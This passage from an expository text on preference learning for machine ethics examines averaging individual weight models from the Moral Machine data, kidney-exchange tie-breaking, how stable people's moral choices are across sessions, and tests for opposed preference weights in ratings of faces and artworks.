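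A linear model can also fit any 14 answers perfectly, even random clicks, as long as none of the 14 difference vectors is a linear combination of the others. This will usually be true of randomly generated dilemmas. When the fit is perfect, only a prior keeps the weights finite, as with the robot and the cup. Noothigattu and colleagues describe plain maximum likelihood with no penalty, so whatever made their software stop optimizing acted as the prior. The stopping point also affects the average, because a visitor whose fitted weights are twice as large counts twice as much.

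To test the learning step, the researchers simulated voters with known weights, generated noisy answers from them and fitted weights to those answers. They ran a Borda count (the rule the charity used) with the true weights and with the fitted ones, and checked how often both gave the same winner. The full version of the paper by Noothigattu and colleagues repeats the test with other settings.

| Simulated voters | Features | Options per decision | Same winner, 30 comparisons each | Same winner, 100 comparisons each |
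|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 | 10 | 5 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The last row is closest to the real data in number of features, but the real visitors gave less than half the smaller number of answers tested. The researchers accept that 14 answers may be too few for accurate individual models. These scores also measure whether the group's choice is right, which is easier than getting each voter right because errors in different directions cancel. Going from 20 voters to 40 helps, and 1.3 million should help much more. The average could therefore be fairly accurate even if nearly every set of weights in it is poor. Errors that visitors share, such as those from the missing feature for swerving, would remain.

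### Why one average can stand in for everyone

The weights can be averaged because the models are linear. If w̄ is the average of everybody's weights, then w̄·x is the average of everybody's utility for outcome x, so a single sum over 23 features replaces 1.3 million of them. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that w̄ is also the best summary in a more formal sense. Everyone's utility for x includes some noise, and the average over all voters is centred on w̄·x. When they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this average and a summary with weights w, the only part that depends on w is

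(w·x − w̄·x)²,

which is zero at w = w̄ for every possible outcome. They would have preferred a summary that matched how often each ranking occurs among the voters. That has no simple formula, so they matched average utilities instead.

The next problem is choosing a voting rule, since different rules can pick different winners. Noothigattu and colleagues solve it with a property they call swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. With a third option c, a–b–c must be at least as common as b–a–c, a–c–b as b–c–a, and c–a–b as c–b–a.

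They prove that in a Thurstone–Mosteller model, an option with a higher average utility swap-dominates every option with a lower one. They also prove that a voting rule will choose the option with the highest average utility, or include it in a tie, if the rule treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Most familiar rules qualify, including the Borda count and counting first places. The car can therefore compute w̄·x for each outcome and pick the highest, without holding a vote. Adding a third outcome also can't change how the car ranks the first two, whereas adding a second pantry to the charity's list did change the ranking of its recipients.

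However, the theorem applies to rankings generated by the summary, and the real voters' rankings may not have this property. Suppose three outcomes differ in one feature, with values 1, 2 and 3. Half the voters always want more of it and half always want less. Nobody ranks the middle outcome first, so a rule that counts first places would never choose it. But the average weight is 0, and a summary with that weight treats all six rankings as equally common. The middle outcome then gets a third of the first places and ties with the other two. The voting rules give the same result for the summary partly because averaging has removed the disagreement between voters.

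The researchers also tested how much averaging changes decisions. With simulated voters, the average picked the same winner as a Borda count over all the individual models in up to 93.9% of cases with five options. With the Moral Machine weights and 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods agreed in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes, falling to 95.1% with ten. Both methods use the same fitted weights, so they would agree just as often if those weights predicted nobody's answers. Agreement also doesn't show which voters the average fails to represent. If two thirds of the voters want one thing and a third want the opposite, both methods pick the majority's choice, which counts as a success in this test.

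### What the average loses

Ravikumar, one of the system's designers, explains in the slides *Ethical Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence* why the system learns so many models. People may share no single ethical objective, so the system should learn several and combine them. Averaging turns them back into a single objective, and anyone who sees only the result can't tell how much the voters disagreed. An even split averages to a weight of 0, which looks like indifference, as it did with the evenly split robot users.

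A weight of 0 is still a defensible decision when the group is evenly split. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that with linear utilities, following the average weights gives the highest total utility, provided one is willing to compare the size of different people's utilities. In an evenly split group, whatever pleases one half displeases the other equally, so ignoring the feature doesn't lower total utility. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the public has no strong views on the feature.

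Minorities also win a smaller share of disputes than their share of the population. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) considers a majority and a minority, each with its own weight vector of length 1, and dilemmas that point in all directions equally often, and calculates how many of the disputes between the two groups the minority wins. When the minority is a third of the population and the angle between the vectors is 60 degrees, it wins 32% of the disputes, close to its share. At 120 degrees it wins 25%, at 150 degrees 16%, and at 180 degrees, where the groups disagree about everything, none. The two robot users who disliked speed were a third of their group, with weights at 90 degrees to the others', and would win about 30%.

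People who know how the average works also have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always report weights that make the average match its true preferences exactly, whatever the minority reports. If neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. The Moral Machine's visitors were using a website for fun and probably weren't trying to do this, but participants in an official consultation might.

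Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate. But if people fall into two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights, the larger group wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. A lottery avoids both problems. It picks one person at random for each decision and uses that person's weights, so a group with a third of the people wins a third of the disputes on average. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have found such lotteries unattractive because they leave too much to chance.

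Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of weights can give each person the same expected benefit as the lottery, provided the system chooses with some randomness and its designers know what mix of decisions it will face. A shared objective can therefore benefit a minority over many decisions. They also show how to maximise total utility subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group. Both methods require people's separate weights, which the average alone doesn't contain.

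### Borrowing from the group when answers are few

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied partial pooling to the Moral Machine. They also replaced the characters with 18 abstract features, such as female, old and doctor. Elderly men and elderly women share the feature "old", so a person's answer about elderly women is also evidence of how they value elderly men.

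The model has three layers. At the top are the group's average weights m and a covariance matrix S, which describes how people in the group differ. The individual weights come next, as draws from a normal distribution:

wᵢ ~ Normal(m, S).

The answers form the bottom layer and follow the usual logistic choice model. The model estimates all three layers together, starting from a prior that centres m on zero. The diagonal of S holds the variance of each weight, so it serves the same purpose as τ² did earlier. The other entries record which weights tend to go together. Kim and colleagues expect, for example, that a culture that highly values infants will also highly value pregnant women. Suppose these two weights each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If a visitor's weight on infants is 1 above the average, the best guess for their weight on pregnancy is 0.8 above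 the average, even if they never saw a pregnant woman in a dilemma.

For the held-out test, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers of 10,000 visitors. They fitted the model to the first eight answers of between 4 and 128 people at a time and predicted each person's other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- one set of weights on the characters, shared by everyone
- one set of weights on the abstract features, shared by everyone
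- separate weights for each person, with no group

The hierarchical model and the shared models kept improving as the number of people grew. The separate fits did not, because each used only one person's answers. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give the numbers. They report that the hierarchical model benefited from both individual weights and a group. This result supports partial pooling for people who have already given eight answers, but it provides little evidence about new people, because everyone tested was also included in the fit.

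The estimated variances also show splits that you can't see from the average. If nobody cares about a feature, the average and variance of its weight are both about 0. If half the group have a weight of +2 and half have −2, the average is still 0 but the variance is 4. A normal distribution describes such a group poorly, because it puts 38% of people between −1 and +1, where there is nobody, and pulls the estimates for people with few answers towards that empty middle. A mixture of several models would describe the two camps better. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their system, but note that their theory of swap-dominance would no longer apply.

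Kim and colleagues also looked at how long 1,727 American visitors took to answer. People answered faster when the model's prediction of their choice was more certain, and slower when the model gave the two outcomes nearly equal utilities. This is a useful check because the model was not fitted to response times. Quick answers may also reveal strong preferences, which could help distinguish someone with large weights from someone who is merely consistent, something choices alone can't do.

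### Do countries differ in strength or in direction?

Awad and colleagues analysed a larger version of the data, with 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, but did not fit weights for individuals. They estimated how much each of nine contrasts, such as young versus old, changed a group's chance of survival. Age made a difference of 49 percentage points, so the younger group survived about 75% of the time. Staying on course was only 6 points more popular than swerving, or about 53% against 47%. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

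About 490,000 visitors also filled in a survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues split them by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and all nine preferences had the same direction in every subgroup. For instance, men favoured saving women, though less strongly than women did.

These are averages, so individuals could still have opposed weights. If younger people survive 75% of the time, everyone might save them three times out of four, or three quarters of visitors might always save them while the rest always save the old. The two dilemmas about age in each session could help separate these explanations. About 6% of visitors would save the older group both times in the first case, and 25% would in the second. Counting these visitors would be a simple first test, though the real figure would also depend on what else differed between the two dilemmas.

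The comparison between countries gave a similar result. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their preferences and found three clusters:

- a Western one, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern one, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern one, mainly Latin America and places with French influence

The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also favoured women and fit people more than the others did, and had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. The clusters differed mostly in how strong these preferences were. Even the preference for saving women had the same direction in nearly all countries.

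Countries with the same preferences can still make opposite decisions if the strength of those preferences differs. Two countries may both prefer to save the young and to save more lives, but if one gives more weight to age and the other to numbers, the first may save one child and the second two elderly people. Some of the differences between countries were correlated with economic conditions and culture. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards people crossing illegally, and those from more individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group.

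The website's public country scores are relative, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a country's preference is absent or reversed. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) explains that the scores run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest. Japan scores 0.00 on saving more lives and the United States 0.68. Japan's preference was thus the weakest of the 117 countries ranked, but it could still be clear.

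The size of the effects also depends on the dilemmas. *ConjointNet* (2025), which reanalysed 15.2 million answers, objects that this type of analysis requires fully randomised dilemmas, which the website did not use. For example, women almost always faced men, and the old faced the young. Awad and colleagues argue in their supplement that these restrictions limit the estimates to dilemmas of this kind but do not bias them. They expected five of the nine effects to halve if dilemmas with similar groups on both sides were included.

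Two recent studies build on averages like these. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits one set of 24 weights to each of 137 countries, which preserves differences between countries but not within them. It then treats each country as a single voter, so a country with a thousand answered dilemmas counts as much as one with millions. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by their distance from the worldwide average. A model could get a perfect score and still differ from every country in how much weight it gives to age or status.

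### Should popular answers decide who dies?

The main objection is that an answer's popularity doesn't make it right. Visitors also preferred, less strongly, to save executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people, and a good summary of their views would include these preferences. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving proposed prohibiting any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the data.

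Awad and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that public preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy, and that their self-selected visitors may not represent their countries. They still think governments should know these preferences, because people have to be willing to buy self-driving cars and accept them on the roads. A government that gives children no special protection should expect to have to explain that choice the first time a self-driving car kills children. I find this convincing, but it supports using the weights to predict public reaction, which doesn't require building them into the car.

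Noothigattu and colleagues designed their system to make the decisions, so they need a stronger defence. They argue that philosophers have debated the right principles for centuries without agreeing, and that an approximation accepted by society is the best available substitute. Lawmakers could add ethical or legal principles over time, and the car would use the average only where those principles gave no answer. This arrangement is reasonable, but it means someone other than the voters must decide which preferences count.

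Choosing the features settles much of that decision, and Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should have been included. Under the German rule, the 18 human characters would become a single count of people, leaving only five features: the number of people, of dogs and of cats, whether the group are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Fourteen answers would be much closer to enough for fitting five weights than for fitting 23, and the car could not act on a preference for executives, however many visitors shared it.

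## Kidney allocation: does one person have one set of weights?

Most visitors to the Moral Machine answered one round of questions, so nobody knows whether they would have given the same answers a week later. There is more evidence on this from research on donated kidneys. Researchers first built an allocation system based on a single round of answers, and several of them later gave the same people the same dilemmas repeatedly.

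A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two pairs can swap kidneys if each pair's donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant, and several sets often tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public preferences to break these ties.

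The researchers first asked 100 crowd workers which characteristics of a patient should count. The workers most often named age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Another 289 crowd workers then compared eight invented patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Each worker judged all 28 pairs. The researchers pooled the 8,092 answers and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with one score per patient.

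| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | no | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | no | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | no | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | no | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

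The model calculates the probability that people will choose one patient over another by dividing the first patient's score by the sum of both scores, so it predicts that they will choose the top patient over the second 81% of the time. The logarithms of the scores are utilities, and they are close to a weighted sum in which being 30 adds about 2.4, drinking rarely about 2.0, and having no cancer about 1.2. Freedman and colleagues caution that the scores measure how reliably people chose a patient, so they don't show that saving the top patient is four times as important as saving the second.

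The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one with the highest total score. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. Patients with each of the eight profiles found matches about equally often without the scores, but when the scores were used, those with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of this effect was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made very little difference, so this system needs only the ranking and largely avoids the problem of how big the weights should be.

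A pooled ranking still leaves out the views of everyone who would have ranked the patients differently. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, refitted the same answers with a normal distribution of weights across people, much as Kim and colleagues did for the Moral Machine. Whenever a pair joins the simulated exchange, the program draws a set of weights at random and uses it to rate the possible recipients of that pair's kidney. The average recipient ranked 3.24th out of the eight profiles by the drawn weights when the program used this method, compared with 3.66th when it used the pooled scores and 4.06th when it used no priorities. This test favours the new method because it scores the matches with the same weights that the method used to choose them.

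The refit also relies on one session per person, averaging seven minutes. If someone was in a stern mood that day and marked down every heavy drinker, the model treats the effect of that mood as a lasting difference between that person and everyone else.

### The same dilemmas over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. Each session repeated the same six dilemmas, with the order of the features and the sides of the screen shuffled to make them harder to recognise. In the first study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, child dependents, drinking and past crimes. The second study used years gained, elderly dependents, waiting time, working hours after the transplant and obesity,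 and showed each repeated dilemma twice per session. The results cover the people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

For each dilemma, the researchers identified the patient each person chose most often and counted how often they chose that patient. On dilemmas where nearly everybody agreed, people made their usual choice about 99% of the time. On the four dilemmas that divided the group most, they did so 86–90% of the time.

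People differed widely in how consistently they answered. On the most evenly divided dilemma, 15 people chose the same patient every time, while four split their answers almost equally. Only five of the 52 people in the second study answered every repeated dilemma the same way each time.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice. For the most divided dilemma, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for answers that matched the usual choice. The number of features that differed between the patients also explained little. The closeness of the decision mattered most. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and found that people changed their minds more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar utilities.

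The logistic choice model predicts this pattern for someone whose weights never change, so a person's answers can change while their values stay the same.

### How changed answers limit accuracy

As with the six robot users, a person's inconsistency limits how accurate any model can be. If 14% of a person's answers to a dilemma go against their usual choice, no model can predict more than 86% of the person's answers to it correctly, unless it also uses information about the moment, such as the person's mood.

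A shared model's ceiling is the share of all answers that went to the more popular patient. Comparing the two ceilings shows how much of a disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. The table compares them for five of Boerstler and colleagues' dilemmas and lists some of the features that differed between the two patients.

| Patient A | Patient B | Ceiling for a shared model | Ceiling for individual models | Gap, in points |
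|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 crimes, no children | no crimes, 2 children | 92.0% | 95.3% | 3.3 |
| no crimes, no children | 2 crimes, 1 child | 59.0% | 89.7% | 30.7 |
| 25 years gained, 5 years waiting | 20 years gained, 7 years waiting | 63.2% | 85.8% | 22.6 |
| 10 years gained, 1 dependent | 20 years gained, no dependents | 52.9% | 86.4% | 33.5 |
| 5 years gained, no dependents | 10 years gained, 2 dependents | 71.9% | 87.9% | 16.0 |

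The first row shows hardly any lasting disagreement. If just one of the 19 people had always chosen the less popular patient, the gap would have been about 5 points. In the fourth row, the group split almost evenly, yet most individuals were fairly consistent.

The individual ceilings are slightly too high because the researchers identified each person's usual choice after seeing all the answers. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would appear 59% consistent on average. But average consistency in the fourth dilemma was 86%, so that group really was divided and not just answering at random.

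Many studies ask each question only twice and report how often the two answers match. If a person makes their usual choice with the same probability q on every question, the two answers differ with probability d = 2q(1 − q), and the ceiling, q, is

(1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

If people are certain about some questions and choose at random on the rest, the ceiling is lower, at 1 − d. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and did so again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, so d is 0.32 and the ceiling lies between 68% and 80%. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases, which is consistent with choosing at random.

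### Noise or a change of mind?

A change in someone's weights would be a more serious problem than wavering over close calls, because their old answers would no longer reflect their weights. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for such changes in 404 people who completed at least three sessions, about two days apart. The patients they compared now had eight features. On average, people went against their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the dilemma, and did so least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

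Both teams also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person agreed. In Boerstler and colleagues' data, they agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73–75%. This gap understates how much more people resembled their earlier selves than they resembled strangers. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used only one session each and so had much larger errors.

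As a control, the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule and found that the session models fitted to those answers agreed 88% of the time. They took the difference between 88% and 80% as evidence that people change how they decide. But the fixed rule had no inconsistency on close calls, and a person with constant weights who was inconsistent on them would also score below 88%. A simulation of such a person would have been a better control.

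The timing of the sessions gives a better test. Answers should differ more between sessions a week apart than between sessions two days apart if people's weights drift, but not if people only waver. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. The drift was small on average over two weeks, though it may be larger over months.

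Some people seem to have drifted more. The researchers split everyone at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models, which put 147 people in the stable half on both and 153 in the unstable half on both. For the unstable group, models trained on one session generally made more errors as time passed, which suggests a real change. The study also reports that this group's weights kept shifting, but its measure adds up the squared changes from session to session, so it can only rise.

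Neural networks trained separately for each person had an error rate on unseen answers 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. Researchers who report a score for each person should therefore also report that person's stability, since a low score may mean a poor model or a person no model could predict. A language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers did worse than the individual networks for all types of people. It also had a different design and trained on a smaller share of each person's answers, so pooling may explain only part of the difference.

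Even people with stable answers relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers more representative, or still working out what they thought, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also need to know people's reasons.

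### Thresholds, priorities and points

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public to ask for those reasons (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Three people cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had learned that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. One person first compared the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if those were close. Another gave each patient a point for each advantage, then counted some advantages more heavily. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature should count.

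A weighted sum can't represent a threshold. Suppose someone assigns 2 more units of utility to a patient with dependents than to one without, whether the patient has one dependent or two. A linear fit to patients with zero, one or two dependents gives a weight of about 1 per dependent. That weight is too low for the first dependent and too high for the second, so the model would favour a patient with two dependents over a patient with one, even though the person thinks they have equal claims.

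Some of what the interviewees said is consistent with linear weights. One interviewee, P17, reported giving waiting time more weight when two patients were otherwise similar. Waiting time would also decide such cases under a weighted sum with fixed weights. When the researchers described five ways of deciding, many interviewees said that weighing the features and adding them up was closest to their own, although they couldn't give exact weights.

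In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), Cousins, Keswani and colleagues designed a model that can learn thresholds. It replaces each weight with a curve that can jump or level off, and lets one feature change the curves of the others. They fitted it to individual participants in Boerstler and colleagues' two studies and tested it on the 30% of each person's answers they had left out of the fit.

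| Model, fitted to each person | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Curves for each feature | 90% | 90% |
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |

For one participant, the curves showed that the first dependent mattered far more than the second, and that years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. The weighted sum missed both patterns but predicted 76% of the person's answers, compared with 78% for the curves. The two models usually agree because a rising curve and a rising line put most pairs of patients in the same order.

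Inconsistent answers may also hide the difference. In the second study, people made their usual choice 93% of the time on average across the six repeated dilemmas. If the other questions were about as hard, a model with 90% accuracy has little room to improve. The linear model's good score is therefore weak evidence that people add up weights.

Methods that choose each question for the information it should provide, like the one in the exoskeleton study, can also work poorly when people use rules of thumb or give unstable answers. In simulations for *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) found that such methods did no better than random questions when the assumed model was badly wrong. The methods sometimes did worse when there were many features and the simulated person's preferences changed drastically, because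 the early answers had influenced which questions came later. They still did better than random questions when there was only a little noise.

### What are people comparing?

People may also compare something other than what the choice model assumes. When the options are two clips of a robot, the standard model assumes that people compare the total reward the robot earns in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead compare regret, meaning how far the robot's behavior in each clip falls short of the best it could have done.

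Suppose a robot five steps from its charger loses 1 point per step and gains 10 on arrival. In one clip it takes three steps towards the charger, and in the other it takes three steps away. It loses 3 points in both, so the standard model predicts that people will choose at random. At the start, the robot could earn at most 10 − 5 = 5 points. After the first clip it can still end with 5, so the regret, the drop in its best possible total, is 0. After the second it is eight steps away and can end with only −3 − 8 + 10 = −1, so the regret is 6. Nearly everyone would presumably prefer the first clip. An analyst who assumes that people compare summed rewards can explain this choice only by concluding that they value steps towards the charger for their own sake.

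The regret model described real people's choices better than summed reward did, and it led to better learned reward functions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to change how people answer so that they fit an assumed model, instead of adopting a better model. The study tested showing participants the quantities that the model assumes they compare, training them to follow the model, and rewording the question. Rewording brought answers closer to the assumed model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings. Showing people the quantities requires already knowing the reward function, so it is only a proof of concept.

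In such an experiment, the researchers know the true reward, so they can test whether the training improved the measurement by checking whether the new answers help to recover it. Kidney allocation has no known answer to check against. If researchers taught people to give each feature points and add them up, a weighted sum would fit better, but partly because people had stopped using their thresholds, which might also change which patient they choose. Training everyone in the same method could also make people look more alike than they are.

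A fairer test would be to ask the same people again some weeks later, without instructions, and see whether their trained answers predict their later choices. Researchers could also show people the cases where their trained and untrained answers conflict and ask which they endorse, as Lee and colleagues did with the food charity's participants.

Kidney comparisons are single decisions, so summed reward and regret don't diverge as they do in the robot clips, but people can still interpret the same feature differently. Some interviewees took a long wait as a sign of urgency, others as a measure of suffering, and others as a place in a queue that a hospital must respect to be fair. A single weight on waiting time combines all three interpretations.

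### When does a difference become a conflict of values?

Suppose everyone in a group prefers patient A but picks A only 86% of the time. Two of them answering once each will disagree 24% of the time, although they want the same thing. If each answers on three different days and the analyst compares their usual choices, they will disagree 10% of the time, or 4% with five days. The repeats should be on different days because a passing mood or a remembered answer can make people look consistent within one sitting.

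The same approach works for weights. An analyst can fit each person's weights separately to the odd-numbered and even-numbered sessions, then call two people opposed on a feature only if their weights for it have opposite signs in both fits. Each fit needs enough answers to make a chance reversal unlikely. People whose weight changes sign between the fits don't belong in either camp. Assigning them to one would exaggerate the split, and a designer might then build two systems for a group that is largely undecided.

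The dilemma that divided Boerstler and colleagues' participants most evenly passes the test of repeated answers, but the disagreement needn't come from opposed weights. One patient had a dependent and the other would gain ten more years of life, so two people who value both could disagree about which matters more. The interviewees who objected to counting dependents wanted to ignore them, which means giving them a weight of zero rather than a negative weight.

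A lasting disagreement can also rest on beliefs about facts. Some interviewees held past drinking against a patient because they expected the new kidney to fail, and others because they thought the patient was to blame for the illness. Evidence that former drinkers do just as well after a transplant should change the first group's answers, but it gives the second group no reason to change theirs. Only the second group's disagreement with people who reject blame altogether is a conflict of values.

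## Faces, artworks and photographs: a direct test for opposed weights

The cases so far don't show how common opposed weights are. The exoskeleton users and the Moral Machine's visitors gave too few answers to determine the signs of their weights, and the food charity's researchers didn't publish the signs. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) looked for opposed weights directly in ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. Higashi wanted to find out whether people differ only in how strongly they weigh a feature, or also in whether they count it for or against something.

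Most of these people rated one item at a time, for example by giving a painting a score from 0 to 100. Some picked the odd one out of three faces, or arranged faces on a screen so that similar ones were close together. Because nobody said which of two options was better, the results don't test the choice models that link weights to pairwise answers. They are still evidence about people's weights, since a weighted sum of features can predict ratings too.

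### Four ways people might differ

In the rating datasets, each item has eight unnamed features, and the predicted rating is their weighted sum plus a constant. An existing image-recognition network first converts each picture into numbers, and the fit then finds the eight combinations of those numbers that best predict the ratings. Higashi also rescaled each person's ratings to the same average and spread, so that a harsh rater and a generous one with the same taste get the same weights.

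The four models differ in how much they let people vary:

- **Shared weights:** everyone has the same weights.
- **Same-sign reweighting:** each shared weight is multiplied by a positive number, which can differ from person to person.
- **Reversal allowed:** a person's weights can take any size and sign.
- **Item offsets:** a person can also like or dislike single items for reasons that the features don't capture.

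Each model can do everything the previous one can. The six robot users had pooled weights on speed and clearance of (0.52, 2), but two of them disliked speed. Same-sign reweighting could shrink the speed weight almost to zero for those two, but only a model that allows reversal could give them their true weight of −2.

### Predicting a stranger from 20 ratings

Higashi's test works like the leave-one-subject-out test but leaves out a tenth of the raters at a time. The model also sees a few judgments from each new person, often 20, before it predicts the rest. One neural network condenses those judgments into four numbers, and a second turns the four numbers into weights. (Developers of language models use similar short descriptions of their users.)

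Four numbers are enough because the networks have already learned from other people how tastes tend to vary, much as in partial pooling. Given only five of a person's face ratings, the first network's estimate predicted the other ratings clearly better than four numbers fitted directly to those five. With 20 to 50 judgments, the two methods did equally well.

The score is the correlation between a person's predicted and actual ratings, averaged over people. Higashi excluded the tested people from the group average used as the baseline. Including them would have inflated the baseline's score by about 0.03, which is roughly how much personal weights improved the score in the largest set of face ratings.

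| Ratings of | Raters tested | Judgments seen per person | Gain from same-sign reweighting | Further gain from allowing reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (London Set) | 2,501 | 20 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| Faces (SCUT-FBP5500) | 60 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Artworks (LAPIS) | 551 | 100 | 0.123 | 0.021 |
| Photographs (EVA) | 175 | 100 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Photographs (AADB) | 55 | 100 | 0.029 | 0.003 |
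| Jokes (Jester) | 5,517 | 50 | 0.056 | 0.004 |

For faces, reweighting was enough, and allowing reversal added almost nothing. Item offsets made predictions much worse for faces outside the training data, lowering the correlation in the London data from 0.44 to 0.20. The offsets had apparently captured reactions to particular faces, which don't help predict reactions to new ones.

Higashi found the same pattern in most of the datasets where people judged how similar faces were, but similarity judgments can't reveal opposed weights. Someone who likes youthful faces and someone who dislikes them can agree that two equally youthful faces are similar. The evidence about direction therefore comes from the two sets of attractiveness ratings. The similarity data do show that a personal model can predict someone's answers better than the majority vote of other people. On 1,000 sets of three faces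 that 24 people each judged, the majority vote of the others matched a person's answer 62.5% of the time. A model based on about 130 of the person's own earlier judgments matched it 64.2% of the time.

The artwork ratings come from a collection of 11,723 works that Maerten, Chen and colleagues present in *LAPIS* (2025). Higashi used ratings from the 553 people who had rated at least 100 works. The correlation was 0.432 with shared weights, 0.554 with reweighting, and 0.575 when reversal was allowed.

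Another of Higashi's measures, closer to a pairwise comparison, takes two artworks with nearly the same average rating and checks whether a model correctly predicts which one a given person rated higher. The group average is correct 51% of the time, reweighting 62%, and the model that allows reversal 63%. For the London faces, the figures are 51%, 57% and 59%.

The results for photographs fell between those for faces and artworks. Allowing reversal helped in one photograph dataset and had no clear effect in the other. The number of raters doesn't explain this difference, because the gain remained when Higashi cut the larger group to 68 people. The datasets also differ in their rating scales, their subjects, and the number of ratings per photograph (five in one, at least 30 in the other).

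The joke ratings show that weak agreement between people isn't evidence of opposed weights. The correlation between a joke's average rating and individual ratings was 0.34, the lowest of any dataset, yet allowing reversal hardly improved the predictions.

### How a same-sign model can hide a reversal

The comparison between models, including the gain of 0.021 for art, understates how much reversals matter, because the reweighting model learns its own features and can include the same property twice with opposite signs.

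Suppose g measures how figurative a painting is, meaning how clearly it depicts recognisable things. The model could learn g as one feature and −g as another, with shared weights of 3 and 1. The utility is then 3g − g = 2g, so people on average like figurative paintings. If one person's multipliers are 0.2 for the first weight and 3 for the second, their utility becomes 0.6g − 3g = −2.4g, and they prefer abstract art even though both multipliers are positive.

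The model trained on artworks made predictions opposite to the group's on abstract art for 16% of the people left out of training, compared with 17% for the model that was free to reverse weights. Some of the large gain from "same-sign" reweighting therefore came from reversals.

Higashi's sign check avoids the problem by fitting each person's weights to that person's ratings, with a penalty on large weights, and comparing them with the pooled weights. It then refits the person's weights, requiring each to be the pooled weight times a number that is zero or more. If these constrained weights predict the person's other ratings worse than the unconstrained ones, the person's taste can't be a stronger or weaker version of the group's. The check still depends somewhat on the features, so Higashi repeated it after randomly rotating them, and the datasets stayed in the same order.

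| | Average loss in correlation from the constraint | Raters who lose more than 0.02 | Raters whose weights as a whole oppose the group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (London Set) | −0.045 | 16% | 1.6% |
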